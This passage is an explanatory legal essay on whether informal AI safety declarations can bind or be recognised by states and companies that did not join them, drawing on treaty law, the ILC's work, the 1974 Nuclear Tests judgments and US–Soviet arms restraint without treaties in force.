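# Whether states and companies outside an informal AI safety agreement can be bound by it or recognise it

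## What it means to be bound by an agreement, and what it means to acknowledge one

Governments and companies have so far handled AI safety across borders mostly through declarations, joint statements and pledges. These are informal agreements, which participants do not intend to be legally binding, and this is one reason they can reach them quickly. Important competitors often do not join. An outsider may ignore an agreement, praise it, copy it, or lose access to a market because of it. International law has rules, most of them much older than AI, for deciding when any of this amounts to a duty. Those rules are based on consent, and they distinguish sharply between an obligation that another state can invoke and a polite acknowledgement that an agreement exists.

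In a hypothetical case, states A and B publish a joint declaration that they will warn each other of serious AI incidents within 72 hours. Their rival, state C, neither joins the declaration nor comments on it. State D does not join either, but its government publishes its own reports on AI incidents. A and B also invite AI companies to sign, but company E, a large developer headquartered in C, does not. Then one of E's systems breaks into computer networks abroad, and C's government learns of it but tells nobody for two weeks. To say that C has broken a rule, A needs a rule that binds C, and the declaration is unlikely to contain one.

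### Treaties and informal accords

A treaty is an agreement between states or international organisations, whatever its title, that is governed by international law and that its parties intend to be binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the main rules. A party to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith. If it fails to, it wrongs the other parties, who can demand that it end the breach and repair the damage. They may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to an earlier breach, such as suspending a duty they owe under a different treaty.

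None of this follows from breaking an informal accord. Forteau (2024) regards this as indisputable in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, written for the United Nations' International Law Commission. A state incurs responsibility only by breaching an obligation, so without an obligation there are no grounds for countermeasures. The disappointed side can still use retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no law. If B hides an incident for a month, A can cancel a visit or stop sharing its own reports, but it cannot stop performing a trade treaty with B. Retorsion may be enough for a state that controls something its counterpart badly wants.

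A treaty differs from an informal accord in what the participants intended, and judges look for that intention in the text and its setting more than in what a minister later says he had in mind. In 1978 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, considered a press communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued after a meeting in Brussels. The judges accepted that a communiqué could in principle be a binding agreement, but concluded from its terms and circumstances that this one did not commit the two countries to bring their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf to the Court. In 1994 the Court reached the opposite conclusion about the minutes of a meeting, which the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a treaty, but the Court found that the minutes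 listed commitments his government had accepted, and it held Bahrain to them.

A document's name does not reliably show whether it is a treaty. In 2017 the International Court of Justice ruled that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty. In May 2025 it ruled that the "Bata Convention", on which Gabon relied against Equatorial Guinea, was not.

Forteau lists about a dozen signs that courts and scholars use to tell a treaty from an informal accord. They include the wording, any clause on entry into force, the negotiators' formal powers, the rank of the people who concluded the text, and whether each government followed its domestic procedure for treaties. Other signs are provisions for monitoring or settling disputes, registration with the UN, and the participants' later behaviour. No single sign is decisive. If the declaration of A and B uses "will" where treaty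 drafters would normally write "shall", has no clause on entry into force, and went before neither parliament, it is almost certainly an informal accord. If it also has a clause that sends disputes to arbitration, the answer is much less certain, even though the title is the same.

### The International Law Commission's draft conclusions

The UN General Assembly created the International Law Commission in 1947 to help develop and codify international law. The legal experts who make up the Commission write texts that are not binding by themselves, though courts and foreign ministries rely on them a good deal. In 2023 the Commission took up non-legally binding agreements and appointed Mathias Forteau, its French member, as special rapporteur to research the topic and propose texts. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, counts some 50 delegations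 that commented in October 2024. Most stressed the practical use of the Commission's work, and many warned it not to damage the flexibility that makes such agreements attractive.

There are five draft conclusions so far. The International Law Commission's Drafting Committee adopted them between 19 and 28 May 2026, according to the Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Documents* (2026). The full Commission provisionally adopted them on 5 June and approved the chapter of its annual report on the topic on 27 July, according to its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026).

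The Commission's set of conclusions is unfinished. Two of the five have footnotes saying that the wording will be revisited. Conclusions on the signs of intention and on legal effects have yet to be written, and Forteau plans to propose them in 2027. Santalova, who assisted the Commission's Russian member, describes the five in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* as adopted "on first reading", but the Commission's bulletin uses that phrase for other topics and not for this one. Governments comment through the General Assembly's legal committee, which was scheduled to debate the Commission's report in late October 2026.

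Draft conclusions 1 and 2 state the purpose of the exercise and do not change any government's internal procedures. Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, between states and international organisations, or between such organisations, which "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, his statement presenting the texts as chair of the Drafting Committee, Fife (2026) explained that "as such" means the participants intend no legal duty, but the agreement may still have legal relevance and may bind one or all of them under domestic law.

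The definition also covers agreements by ministries, government agencies and territorial units, so an arrangement between two national AI safety institutes could fall within it. It excludes private entities. The Committee left out the phrase "other entities" because readers might have taken it to include them.

Under draft conclusion 4, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on whether the participants intended it to be. If the text is silent on the point, the reader weighs all the signs together, case by case. Many informal accords now contain a disclaimer stating that they are not legally binding. Under draft conclusion 5, such a disclaimer is "normally sufficient" to settle what the participants intended. Forteau had first proposed "sufficient", but the Committee added "normally" because other provisions, such as a dispute settlement clause, may contradict the disclaimer. Members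 disagreed over whether a disclaimer creates a presumption. Several also stressed that the absence of a disclaimer does not by itself make a text binding, which matters for AI declarations drafted in a hurry.

Two complications raised in the debate could also arise with an AI accord. First, a largely non-binding text can contain a binding provision. Santalova gives the example of the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, an African instrument on crime at sea, which is expressly non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance. Forteau had taken the view that a single binding provision makes the whole text a treaty; after the debate he undertook to address such exceptions in the commentary. An AI declaration made up mostly of aspirations could likewise include one binding clause on incident warnings. Second, Fife noted that a participant who joins later may not share the intention of those who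 negotiated the text. If D signed next year, A and B could not simply assume that D understood the 72 hours as they did.

The legal effects of a non-binding agreement are harder to determine. Forteau's 2024 report lists possible effects for study without endorsing them. An informal agreement may guide the interpretation of a treaty. It may serve as evidence of custom or help a customary rule to form. A binding instrument may incorporate it, as happened in 2015 when the UN Security Council annexed the Iran nuclear deal to a resolution. By joining, a participant may have consented to conduct that would otherwise violate its rights. Scholars also repeatedly ask whether estoppel and acquiescence apply, two doctrines that can hold a state to what it has said or to its failure to object.

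Governments have been more reluctant to accept that informal agreements have legal effects. Duncan Hollis, rapporteur for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, reported in 2018 that none of the states in the Americas that answered his questionnaire acknowledged any. Forteau finds the answers more nuanced. The Dominican Republic and Peru, for instance, had denied only *binding* effects. Santalova writes that in the Commission's 2026 debate, members spoke of interpretation, custom and the use of informal agreements as a step towards a treaty, but were more cautious about estoppel and good faith.

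Fewer sources of legal obligation apply to a state outside the agreement, such as C. Consent and estoppel require some act by the state concerned, and C has taken none. A customary rule or a Security Council resolution could bind C without its signature, but the duty would then come from the custom or the resolution rather than the agreement.

### Outsiders and treaties: Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention

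Treaties do bind their parties, so the rules on how treaties affect outsiders show the most that any agreement could do to a state that did not join. The Vienna Convention calls such a state a third state. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent.

Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. If A and B turned their declaration into a treaty and added a clause requiring C to report incidents too, the clause would not bind C until C accepted it in a note, letter or other document. A friendly speech would not be enough, and neither would several years of prompt warnings. If C did accept, it would in effect conclude a second, smaller agreement with A and B, and its duty would rest on that agreement.

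A third state can acquire rights more easily than obligations. Under Article 36, the parties must intend to give the right to that state, to a group to which it belongs or to all states, and the third state must assent. The Convention presumes assent as long as nothing indicates the contrary, unless the treaty provides otherwise. So if the treaty entitled every state to receive warnings, C could claim them without first accepting in writing. But a state that exercises such a right must comply with the conditions attached to it. If A and B share warnings only with governments that keep them confidential, C must keep any warnings it receives confidential.

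Under Article 37, an obligation that a third state has accepted can be changed or revoked only with the consent of the parties and the third state, unless they agreed otherwise. The parties can change or revoke a third state's right without its consent, unless it is established that they meant the right to be irrevocable or open to change only with that consent.

Under Article 38, the four preceding articles do not prevent a treaty rule from becoming binding on a third state as customary international law. The rule's wording then comes from the treaty, but the rule is binding because states follow it in practice and believe the law requires them to. The United States and France have never joined the Vienna Convention, but governments and courts generally treat its rules on third states as custom, so this makes little difference here.

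These rules apply to treaties, and the declaration by A and B is not a treaty. If it gives B no legal claim against A, it can hardly give A a legal claim against C. C also cannot use Article 35, directly or by analogy, to accept an obligation that the declaration never created. But C could still write to A, "We undertake to warn you within 72 hours." C's letter would then create the duty, even though the content of the promise came from the declaration. When someone claims that an informal agreement binds an outsider, it is therefore useful to ask what else creates the duty.

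### Where else a duty could come from

A unilateral declaration is a statement by one state alone. It binds that state if made publicly and with the intention to be bound, even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return. The ICJ, for example, held France to its 1974 promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. D's incident reports are only unilateral disclosures, because D has published facts about this year without promising anything about next year.

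Acquiescence is consent that others infer from a state's silence when the circumstances called for an objection. If A and B declare promises only to each other, without taking anything from C or requiring anything of it, C has no occasion to object, and its silence is not acquiescence. C's silence could count as consent if A and B had publicly claimed that C shared the duty and had acted on that claim for years with C's knowledge.

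Estoppel bars a state from going back on a clear representation that another state has relied on to its detriment. Unlike a binding unilateral declaration, it requires both reliance and resulting harm. If C had repeatedly assured A that it would pass on any warning about E's systems, and A had shut down its own monitoring as a result, A would have the start of an estoppel argument, which it would not have if C had merely stayed silent.

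Customary international law, or custom, consists of unwritten rules that arise from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, is the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. Custom binds even states that never expressly agreed to the rule, except for persistent objectors, which are states that objected while the rule was forming and have kept objecting since. Two governments exchanging warnings for political reasons fall far short of a general practice, and an express statement that they act voluntarily counts against *opinio juris*.

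Older custom may matter more to C than any new rule. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of a minefield in Albanian waters. No agreement between the two countries required the warning, and the Court relied on general principles, including that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. A could try to bring a similar claim against C, which knew about E's system and kept quiet, but the claim would not rely on the 72-hour deadline. An intrusion into computer networks is also very different from mines that threaten lives in a strait, and A would need to show that the intrusion violated its rights and that C knew enough, early enough, to act.

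Domestic law is the law a state makes for persons and activities within its reach. European Union law works similarly here, since much of it applies directly to companies in the member states. A could pass a statute that copies the declaration word for word and requires a report within 72 hours from every company that sells AI services in A. The statute would bind those companies from the day it took effect.

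### Why companies stand apart

Of these sources, domestic law is generally the one that binds companies. International agreements place duties on states, and private firms are not parties to them. International law applies directly to private persons in some fields, the best known being war crimes, but not in AI incident reporting. A government that has promised other governments something about AI therefore has to use statutes, licences, procurement contracts or liability rules to bind its companies to that promise.

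Which government can regulate E depends on where E is based and where it does business. C can regulate E because E has its headquarters there, and A can set conditions for products that E sells in A. If C stays out and E sells nothing in A or B, the two signatories have no legal authority over E, though they may still bar their own firms from supplying it. E's signature would have changed little, because a company that signs a political declaration does not become party to a treaty, and whether its promise has any legal effect depends on domestic contract and consumer law.

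E's conduct does not automatically count as C's either. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a private company's acts count as the state's chiefly when the company exercises governmental powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. C might have its own duty, which lawyers call due diligence, to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm abroad. How far this duty extends is unsettled enough that the Commission took up a first report on the subject, by Penelope Ridings, in the summer of 2026.

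### What the other side may demand

The table uses the invented case to show the positions an outsider or participant can take. Recognition here means letting an accord, or someone's compliance with it, affect one's own dealings.

| Position | Example | What the other side may demand | What it may do if disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | C says nothing about the declaration. | Nothing on the strength of the declaration. A may ask C for information, and C may decline. | Criticism and retorsion. |
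| Acknowledgement | C's foreign minister welcomes the declaration as a useful step. | Nothing further, though A can quote the minister's words back to C. | Criticism and retorsion. |
| Political commitment | A and B promise each other warnings, or D announces that it will follow the same deadline without intending a legal duty. | Performance as a matter of politics, and an explanation when it fails. | Retorsion, including an end to reciprocal warnings. No countermeasures and no legal claim to compensation. |
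| Recognition | A's regulator waives an inspection for companies that report within 72 hours, and E applies for the waiver. | E may ask the regulator to apply its own rule, as far as A's law allows. A may ask E to meet the conditions of the waiver. | E may appeal under A's law. A may refuse or withdraw the waiver. |
| Legal duty | C undertakes in a binding form to warn A within 72 hours. | Performance, an end to any breach, and reparation for the damage. | Countermeasures within legal limits, and a court case if a court has jurisdiction. |

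The table's rows are ordered only roughly by legal weight, and even less closely by practical weight. A's waiver puts no duty on C, but it gives E a reason to report quickly, which the declaration did not. At the other end of the table, there may be no court to rule on a legal duty, because the ICJ hears a dispute only when both states have accepted its jurisdiction. A could have a valid claim against C and still have to pursue it through diplomats.

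## France's 1974 promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests

The main authority on promises that a state makes alone is a pair of judgments that the International Court of Justice delivered on 20 December 1974. Australia and New Zealand had each sued France to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The Court held that French leaders had promised to end the tests, largely in remarks to the press, and that the promise bound France even though neither Australia nor New Zealand had accepted it. It did not rule on whether the tests were lawful. In *Word Made Law*, an early commentary, Franck (1975) called the two judgments essentially identical, so Australia's case can represent both.

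### What French officials said

According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. The main site, Mururoa atoll, lies about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia claimed that fallout had reached its territory. France answered that the quantities were negligible and endangered nobody's health. In January 1973 the Australian government asked France to stop and to give a formal assurance that it would hold no more such tests. France did neither, and in May Australia took the case to the Court.

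France replied that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction, and it sent nobody to the hearings. In June 1973 the Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case was pending. France nevertheless held two more series of tests, in mid-1973 and mid-1974. Shortly before, during and after the second series, French officials made several statements about future testing.

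| Date in 1974 | Speaker and setting | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | President's office, communiqué | France will be "in a position" to move to underground explosions once it has finished the summer's tests. |
| 10 June | French embassy in Wellington, note to New Zealand's foreign ministry | The coming atmospheric tests will be the last "in the normal course of events". |
| 25 July | President, press conference | He had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. |
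| 16 August | Defence minister, television interview | The government had done its best to ensure that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. |
| 25 September | Foreign minister, UN General Assembly | France has taken steps to continue its programme underground as early as next year. |
| 11 October | Defence minister, press conference | There will be no atmospheric tests in 1975. He agreed that he had not added "in the normal course of events". |

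None of the passages the Court quoted contains the word "promise" or "undertake", and several read like news of a technical milestone. Australia's Attorney-General, Lionel Murphy, told the Court in July that the June communiqué was not a "firm, explicit and binding undertaking". In September he told the Australian Senate that a statement about taking steps to test underground is very different from an assurance that atmospheric tests are over. He said that, in legal terms, Australia had nothing from France that protected it.

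### How the Court reached its ruling

The judges first considered what Australia wanted from the case. They concluded that it wanted the tests to stop, and that a ruling on their legality was only a way to achieve this. If France already had a legal duty to stop, the court had nothing left to decide. The case therefore depended on whether the French statements had created such a duty.

For a statement to bind a state, the Court required only that the statement be public and that the state intend to be bound by it. Other states did not have to reply, and the statement could be oral or written. The Court cautioned, however, that many unilateral acts create no obligation, and that judges should interpret a statement restrictively when it would limit a state's freedom of action.

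A head of state speaks for the state in international relations, so the President's public statements were acts of France. His ministers spoke under his authority, and the Court considered all the statements together. The President had said in July, without qualification, that the tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister had agreed that he was leaving out the qualifying phrase used in the Wellington note. The Court therefore concluded that any proviso the phrase had once implied no longer applied.

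It mattered more that France had spoken publicly to the world at large. The International Court of Justice held that France "was bound to assume" that other states might take note of its statements and rely on them. The judges inferred an undertaking to the international community as a whole from the substance of the statements and the circumstances in which French officials made them. This new duty came from France's own words and not from an older rule, so it made no difference that France had always maintained that its tests broke no rule of international law.

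The Court reasoned that the binding force of a unilateral declaration, like that of a treaty, rests on good faith. Other states may therefore trust such a declaration and demand that the state that made it respect it. The Court concluded that France had not kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

Murphy's doubts did not help or harm either side. The Court said that it had to form its own view of what France meant, and that Australia was in no way a party to the text. It found by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object, but Australia could ask for an examination of the situation if the basis of the judgment were affected.

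The 1974 judgment in New Zealand's case also allowed it to ask the Court to re-examine the situation if the basis of the judgment was affected. New Zealand did so in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests. The Court dismissed the request because the 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests. France had promised to stop only those tests, so its promise did not oblige it to stop underground ones.

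### Whether France had promised anything

Judge Federico de Castro accepted that the French statements were clear, formal, repeated and seriously meant, but he could not find in them a wish to be legally bound. De Castro (1974), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*, set out three ways to read them: as the announcement of a programme, as a simple promise, or as a promise that creates a legal obligation. A government that announces a policy does not give up the power to change its mind, least of all on national defence, where it may one day think atmospheric tests necessary again. He wrote that "not every statement of intent is a promise". He added that legal systems generally require something in return before a promise binds, and let the promiser withdraw it until the other side accepts. He thought France regarded its statements as political.

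Much in the record supports him. Australia had asked for exactly the assurance that the Court later found France had given, and in its 1973 request for interim measures it complained that France had expressly refused to give one. France also denied that the Court had jurisdiction. It would be odd for a government in that position to use a press conference to take on a permanent legal duty towards every other state.

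But the French officials knew that two lawsuits about these tests were pending. De Castro himself thought they must have been able to consider how their words might affect the proceedings. A president who says in those circumstances that the tests are ending can expect the plaintiffs and the judges to take him at his word. The Court's finding of "intention" is therefore about what his audience was entitled to understand, more than about what the President had in mind.

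Franck welcomed the ruling on the whole, but argued that when an official with apparent authority expressly commits his state to a course of conduct, nobody should need to ask whether the state intends to be bound. It should be enough that other states with an interest at stake could reasonably take the statement as a commitment. He considered the ruling an important but defensible step beyond the earlier cases. In the best known of these, from 1933, the Court's predecessor held Norway to its foreign minister's assurance to Denmark that his government would make no difficulties over Danish plans for Greenland. Denmark had offered a matching assurance about Spitsbergen, whereas France received nothing in return for its statement.

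No state had relied on France's promise, either. Australia and New Zealand continued their lawsuits and argued that the statements were inconclusive. Franck remarked that only the Court acted on the promise, by closing the case because of it. He also noted that this outcome spared the judges a confrontation. France might well have ignored a ruling that the tests were illegal, as it had already tested in spite of the interim order. The judges' strong practical motive for finding a promise is a reason not to read too much into the judgment, and later courts have been harder to persuade.

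### Later rulings that narrowed the test

In 1975 the president of Mali told a news agency that his government would comply with an African mediation commission's decision on Mali's border with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this statement bound Mali, but a chamber of the International Court of Justice disagreed in the *Frontier Dispute* case of 1986. The chamber held that whether such a statement is binding "all depends on the intention of the State in question" (quoted in the International Law Commission's 2006 *Guiding Principles* on unilateral declarations), and it called for particular caution when a statement has no specific addressee.

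The chamber also explained why France's case had been different. France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia or New Zealand without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful, so it could commit itself only by a unilateral statement. Mali and its neighbour could have accepted the commission's findings in the normal way, by a formal agreement. By the same reasoning, if governments could sign a binding agreement on AI testing or incident reporting but make parallel statements instead, a court has a reason to conclude that they did not want to be bound.

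In *Armed Activities* (2006), the Court considered how precise a statement must be to bind a state. Rwanda's justice minister had told a UN human rights body that Rwanda would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. The Democratic Republic of the Congo argued that Rwanda could therefore no longer rely on a reservation that kept genocide disputes out of the Court. The Court accepted that a minister responsible for a technical field may sometimes bind the state on matters within that field. But the minister had not named the treaty in question or given a precise date, so the Court treated her words as a very general declaration of intent.

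Bolivia's claim against Chile also failed, in 2018. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and it argued that decades of Chilean statements had created a duty to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the Pacific. The Court found that Chile had expressed a willingness to negotiate but had not phrased this as a legal obligation. Evidently, a state's ministers and presidents can repeat such an offer for many years without creating a legal duty to negotiate.

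The French statements would probably still pass the test of clarity, because they identified the activity and the date it would end. The evidence of intention looks weaker when they are compared with the Chilean statements, since neither used the language of legal obligation. The main difference is that France made its statements during a pending case in which the plaintiff had told the judges what assurance would satisfy it.

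### The Guiding Principles of 2006

The International Law Commission adopted ten Guiding Principles in August 2006, after nine reports from its special rapporteur. According to the ninth report, members had repeatedly doubted whether such diverse acts could be codified as draft articles, and some preferred guidelines that would give states more certainty. The principles apply only to formal declarations meant to create obligations. The preamble notes that informal conduct, and sometimes even silence, can also bind a state if others may reasonably rely on it, but the Commission did not set out rules for that.

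Most of the principles restate the 1974 judgment. A declaration can be oral or written, and a state can address it to one other state or to everyone. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind the state by virtue of their office, and other officials can do so within their own field if the state has authorised them. Limits in domestic law do not always free a state from a declaration. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later voided under Colombian law because he had lacked the authority to send it, but Colombia has not challenged the commitment internationally.

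Under principle 7, a declaration creates obligations only if it is stated in clear and specific terms, and anyone interpreting it must look first at the text and resolve doubts about its scope restrictively. The Commission attributes the requirement of clear and specific terms to the 1974 judgment, but the Court wrote there only that such declarations "may be, and often are, very specific". Later case law made specificity a condition.

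Under Principle 3, other states' reactions are also evidence of a declaration's legal effect. When the five permanent members of the Security Council gave assurances in 1995 to states without nuclear weapons, those states questioned whether the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission notes that the wording confirmed their doubts. This seems to conflict with the Court's decision to give no weight to Australia's doubts about France's statements. The two can be reconciled if other states' reactions help to show how an audience understood a declaration, but no single state can decide what it means.

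A state may withdraw a binding declaration, but under principle 10 it may not do so arbitrarily. Three considerations count in particular:

- any terms on withdrawal in the declaration itself;
- how far the states to which it owes the obligation have relied on it;
- whether circumstances have changed fundamentally, which the Commission ties to the narrow rule that treaty law applies to such changes.

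So reliance, which a declaration does not need in order to bind, can still decide how hard it is to escape.

Principle 9 is the most important provision for outsiders. Under it, one state's declaration creates no obligation for another state unless that state clearly accepts it. The Commission carries this rule over from Article 34 of the Vienna Convention and discusses one apparent exception. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed American rights over the continental shelf, which limited what other states could do there. Other governments did not formally accept the proclamation, but they soon made similar claims, and their duty came from the customary rule that grew out of this practice.

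### Three statements about AI

State D in the earlier example published its own incident reports without joining A and B's declaration. Suppose D also owns a large AI laboratory, and its prime minister speaks about the laboratory's models at the UN General Assembly. She clearly has the authority to speak for D, and her statement is clearly public, so only her wording varies.

"We test every model before release" is a disclosure, like D's incident reports. D will not break a promise if it stops testing next year. If the statement was false when D made it, other governments will have good reason to distrust D, but they still cannot demand that it test the next model. Murphy's distinction between an assertion and an assurance applies fairly easily here.

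The distinction is not always clear. The French foreign minister also described steps that France had taken, and the Court counted his words towards a binding commitment, but it read them together with the President's statement that the tests would be the last. D's disclosure would need similar statements alongside it, such as a series of later speeches in which the prime minister says that D will never release an untested model. Repeating the disclosure every year would not make it a commitment.

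The disclosure does not bind C either. Under principle 9, even a solemn promise by D would not bind C, and D has not made one. C may feel pressure to publish something similar, and its citizens may ask why it does not, but the disclosure gives D no legal claim against C. C would not become bound by praising D for its openness, because praise is not a clear acceptance of a duty to test.

"We will pause if others do" is about future conduct, so it comes closer to a binding promise. A state can attach a condition to a binding promise, and no general rule makes such a promise void. But the terms here are unclear. "Others" might mean A and B, all states with advanced laboratories, or companies as well. A pause might cover training, release or both, and could be as short as a week. A court that interprets unclear promises narrowly would find little to enforce. It would also note, as the chamber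 did with Mali, that states normally arrange reciprocal restraint by agreement.

A more careful drafter could write: "If A and B both stop training models above a stated size by 1 January, D will stop on the same day for six months, and D regards this as a legal obligation." D would have to pause if both A and B met the condition, but not if only one did. A and B would still be free to carry on training, since D cannot bind them by announcing a condition. Statements by Chinese and American leaders about AI need the same close reading. Where they express only a readiness to talk, the ruling on Chile is the nearest precedent.

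The unconditional sentence might be: "From 1 January we will not release any model that our national institute has not tested." This is more specific than the Rwandan minister's statement because it names an act, a date and a body that will do the testing. Whether it binds D still depends on whether D intended to be bound. Under the 1974 reasoning, it probably would bind D if the prime minister said it to reassure neighbours who had demanded such a commitment. Since 1986, a cautious judge would want clearer evidence of that intention, such as the words "D undertakes, as a matter of international law". If the prime minister called it "current policy", D would have a strong argument that it had promised nothing.

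Even the strongest version would have narrow effects. "Release" does not obviously include use inside the laboratory or by D's armed forces, just as "atmospheric" did not include underground tests. D could also withdraw the promise for a good reason, for example if the tests had become useless for newer systems, though this would be harder if A had since dropped its own safeguards. The Guiding Principles would not cover the same statement from a private developer such as E.

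Estoppel is the only way the bare disclosure could later be used against D. Suppose that A requires a safety inspection for imported AI systems, and that D repeatedly assures A's regulator that the laboratory has tested each model it exports. D knows that A is waiving inspections because of these assurances. The laboratory then quietly stops testing, D keeps sending the same assurances, and one of the untested systems damages A's electricity grid. A could argue that D may not defend itself by saying that it never vouched for the tests, or that A should have inspected the system. That argument would not give B a claim if B had not relied on the assurances, and it would not oblige D to test models in general. D could avoid the problem for future shipments by first telling A that the laboratory had stopped testing.

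## Nuclear limits that rivals kept without a treaty in force

Nuclear powers have often relied on promises of the form "we will hold back if you do", although such promises give a court little to enforce. Since 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have repeatedly announced limits on their nuclear forces that no treaty in force required. Some of these limits lasted for years. Several countries that never signed the treaty banning nuclear tests have also announced that they will not test.

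### The parallel statements of 1977

The Interim Agreement of 1972, reached in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), set the first US–Soviet limits on long-range nuclear missiles. It froze both countries' land-based launchers and capped those on submarines for five years. By September 1977 the agreement was about to expire and its successor was not ready. US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance announced that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while talks continued, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union issued an almost identical statement within days.

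Neither government meant to take on a legal duty. American law required Congress to approve any obligation to limit the country's forces, and the Carter administration told senators that it was announcing a policy, not concluding an agreement. The two governments' statements were public and fairly specific, like France's 1974 promise, but each government stated only its intention and made its restraint depend on the other's.

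Each side checked the other with satellites, radars and listening posts, which diplomats call national technical means. Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could interfere with this equipment or deliberately hide its launchers from it. A missile silo takes a long time to build, and both silos and submarines in shipyards are hard to hide from satellites. The two governments also raised their doubts in a standing commission that met in private. The 1977 statements had no end date, and the United States gave up the limits only in 1986, together with those of SALT II.

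### SALT II, signed but never ratified

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, a ceiling that was to fall to 2,250. Up to 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with several warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but in 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and the Soviet government gave a similar assurance.

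Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The Reagan administration applied this rule as customary international law in a report to Congress in January 1984. It argued that both countries had this duty until 1981, when the United States told Moscow that it would not ratify. By that reasoning, any Soviet breach before then violated a legal obligation, while any later breach of the same limits violated only a political commitment.

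The checking worked much as it had before. Soviet shipyards cut the missile compartments out of older submarines as new ones entered service, and American satellites could photograph the result. In 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit. But the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed, and it never cut them to the 2,250 that the treaty would have required. American officials also accused it of deploying a forbidden second type of new missile and encoding the radio signals from its missile tests. Moscow denied both charges, and the satellites used to count launchers could not show what a missile was designed to do.

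In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would base American forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. He also retired two more old submarines, but said this was because overhauling them would cost too much. That November the US Air Force put its 131st cruise-missile bomber into service, taking the United States over the 1,320 limit. The Soviet government condemned the step but said it would keep to the limits for the time being. It could not claim a breach of treaty, because the treaty had never entered into force and would in any case have expired at the end of 1985.

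### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992

Tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, are smaller and harder to count than the long-range weapons covered by SALT. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The governments made these announcements without negotiating a text, because Washington feared that the Soviet state would lose control of its warheads and a treaty would have taken years.

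These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were not meant to be legally binding. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called them "political – and therefore not legally binding – commitments" in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry took a similar position in 2004, when it answered American complaints by describing its measures as acts of goodwill, not obligations.

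The two governments did not agree to any inspections or exchange of data, and they still dispute what Russia did. Moscow brought the tactical warheads in other former Soviet republics back to Russia by mid-1992, and outside estimates put its present tactical stockpile at between one and two thousand, down from well over ten thousand in 1991. But Russia has never let anyone verify the cuts, and it has kept weapons of kinds it said it would eliminate. DiNanno's claim that Russia failed to remove or destroy its shorter-range weapons, and instead modernised and expanded them, is too sweeping. The initiatives have no formal end date, and the American complaint about them became one of the arguments for letting New START lapse.

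### New START and the limits that outlived it

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals. Its main limits were 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it carried, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty provided for inspections. These stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

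Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 but promised to keep to its numerical limits until 2026. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) justifies the suspension by citing an American "material breach" and a fundamental change in the security situation, and describes the promise as voluntary. The United States regarded the suspension as legally invalid, so in its view the treaty still required Russia to respect the limits.

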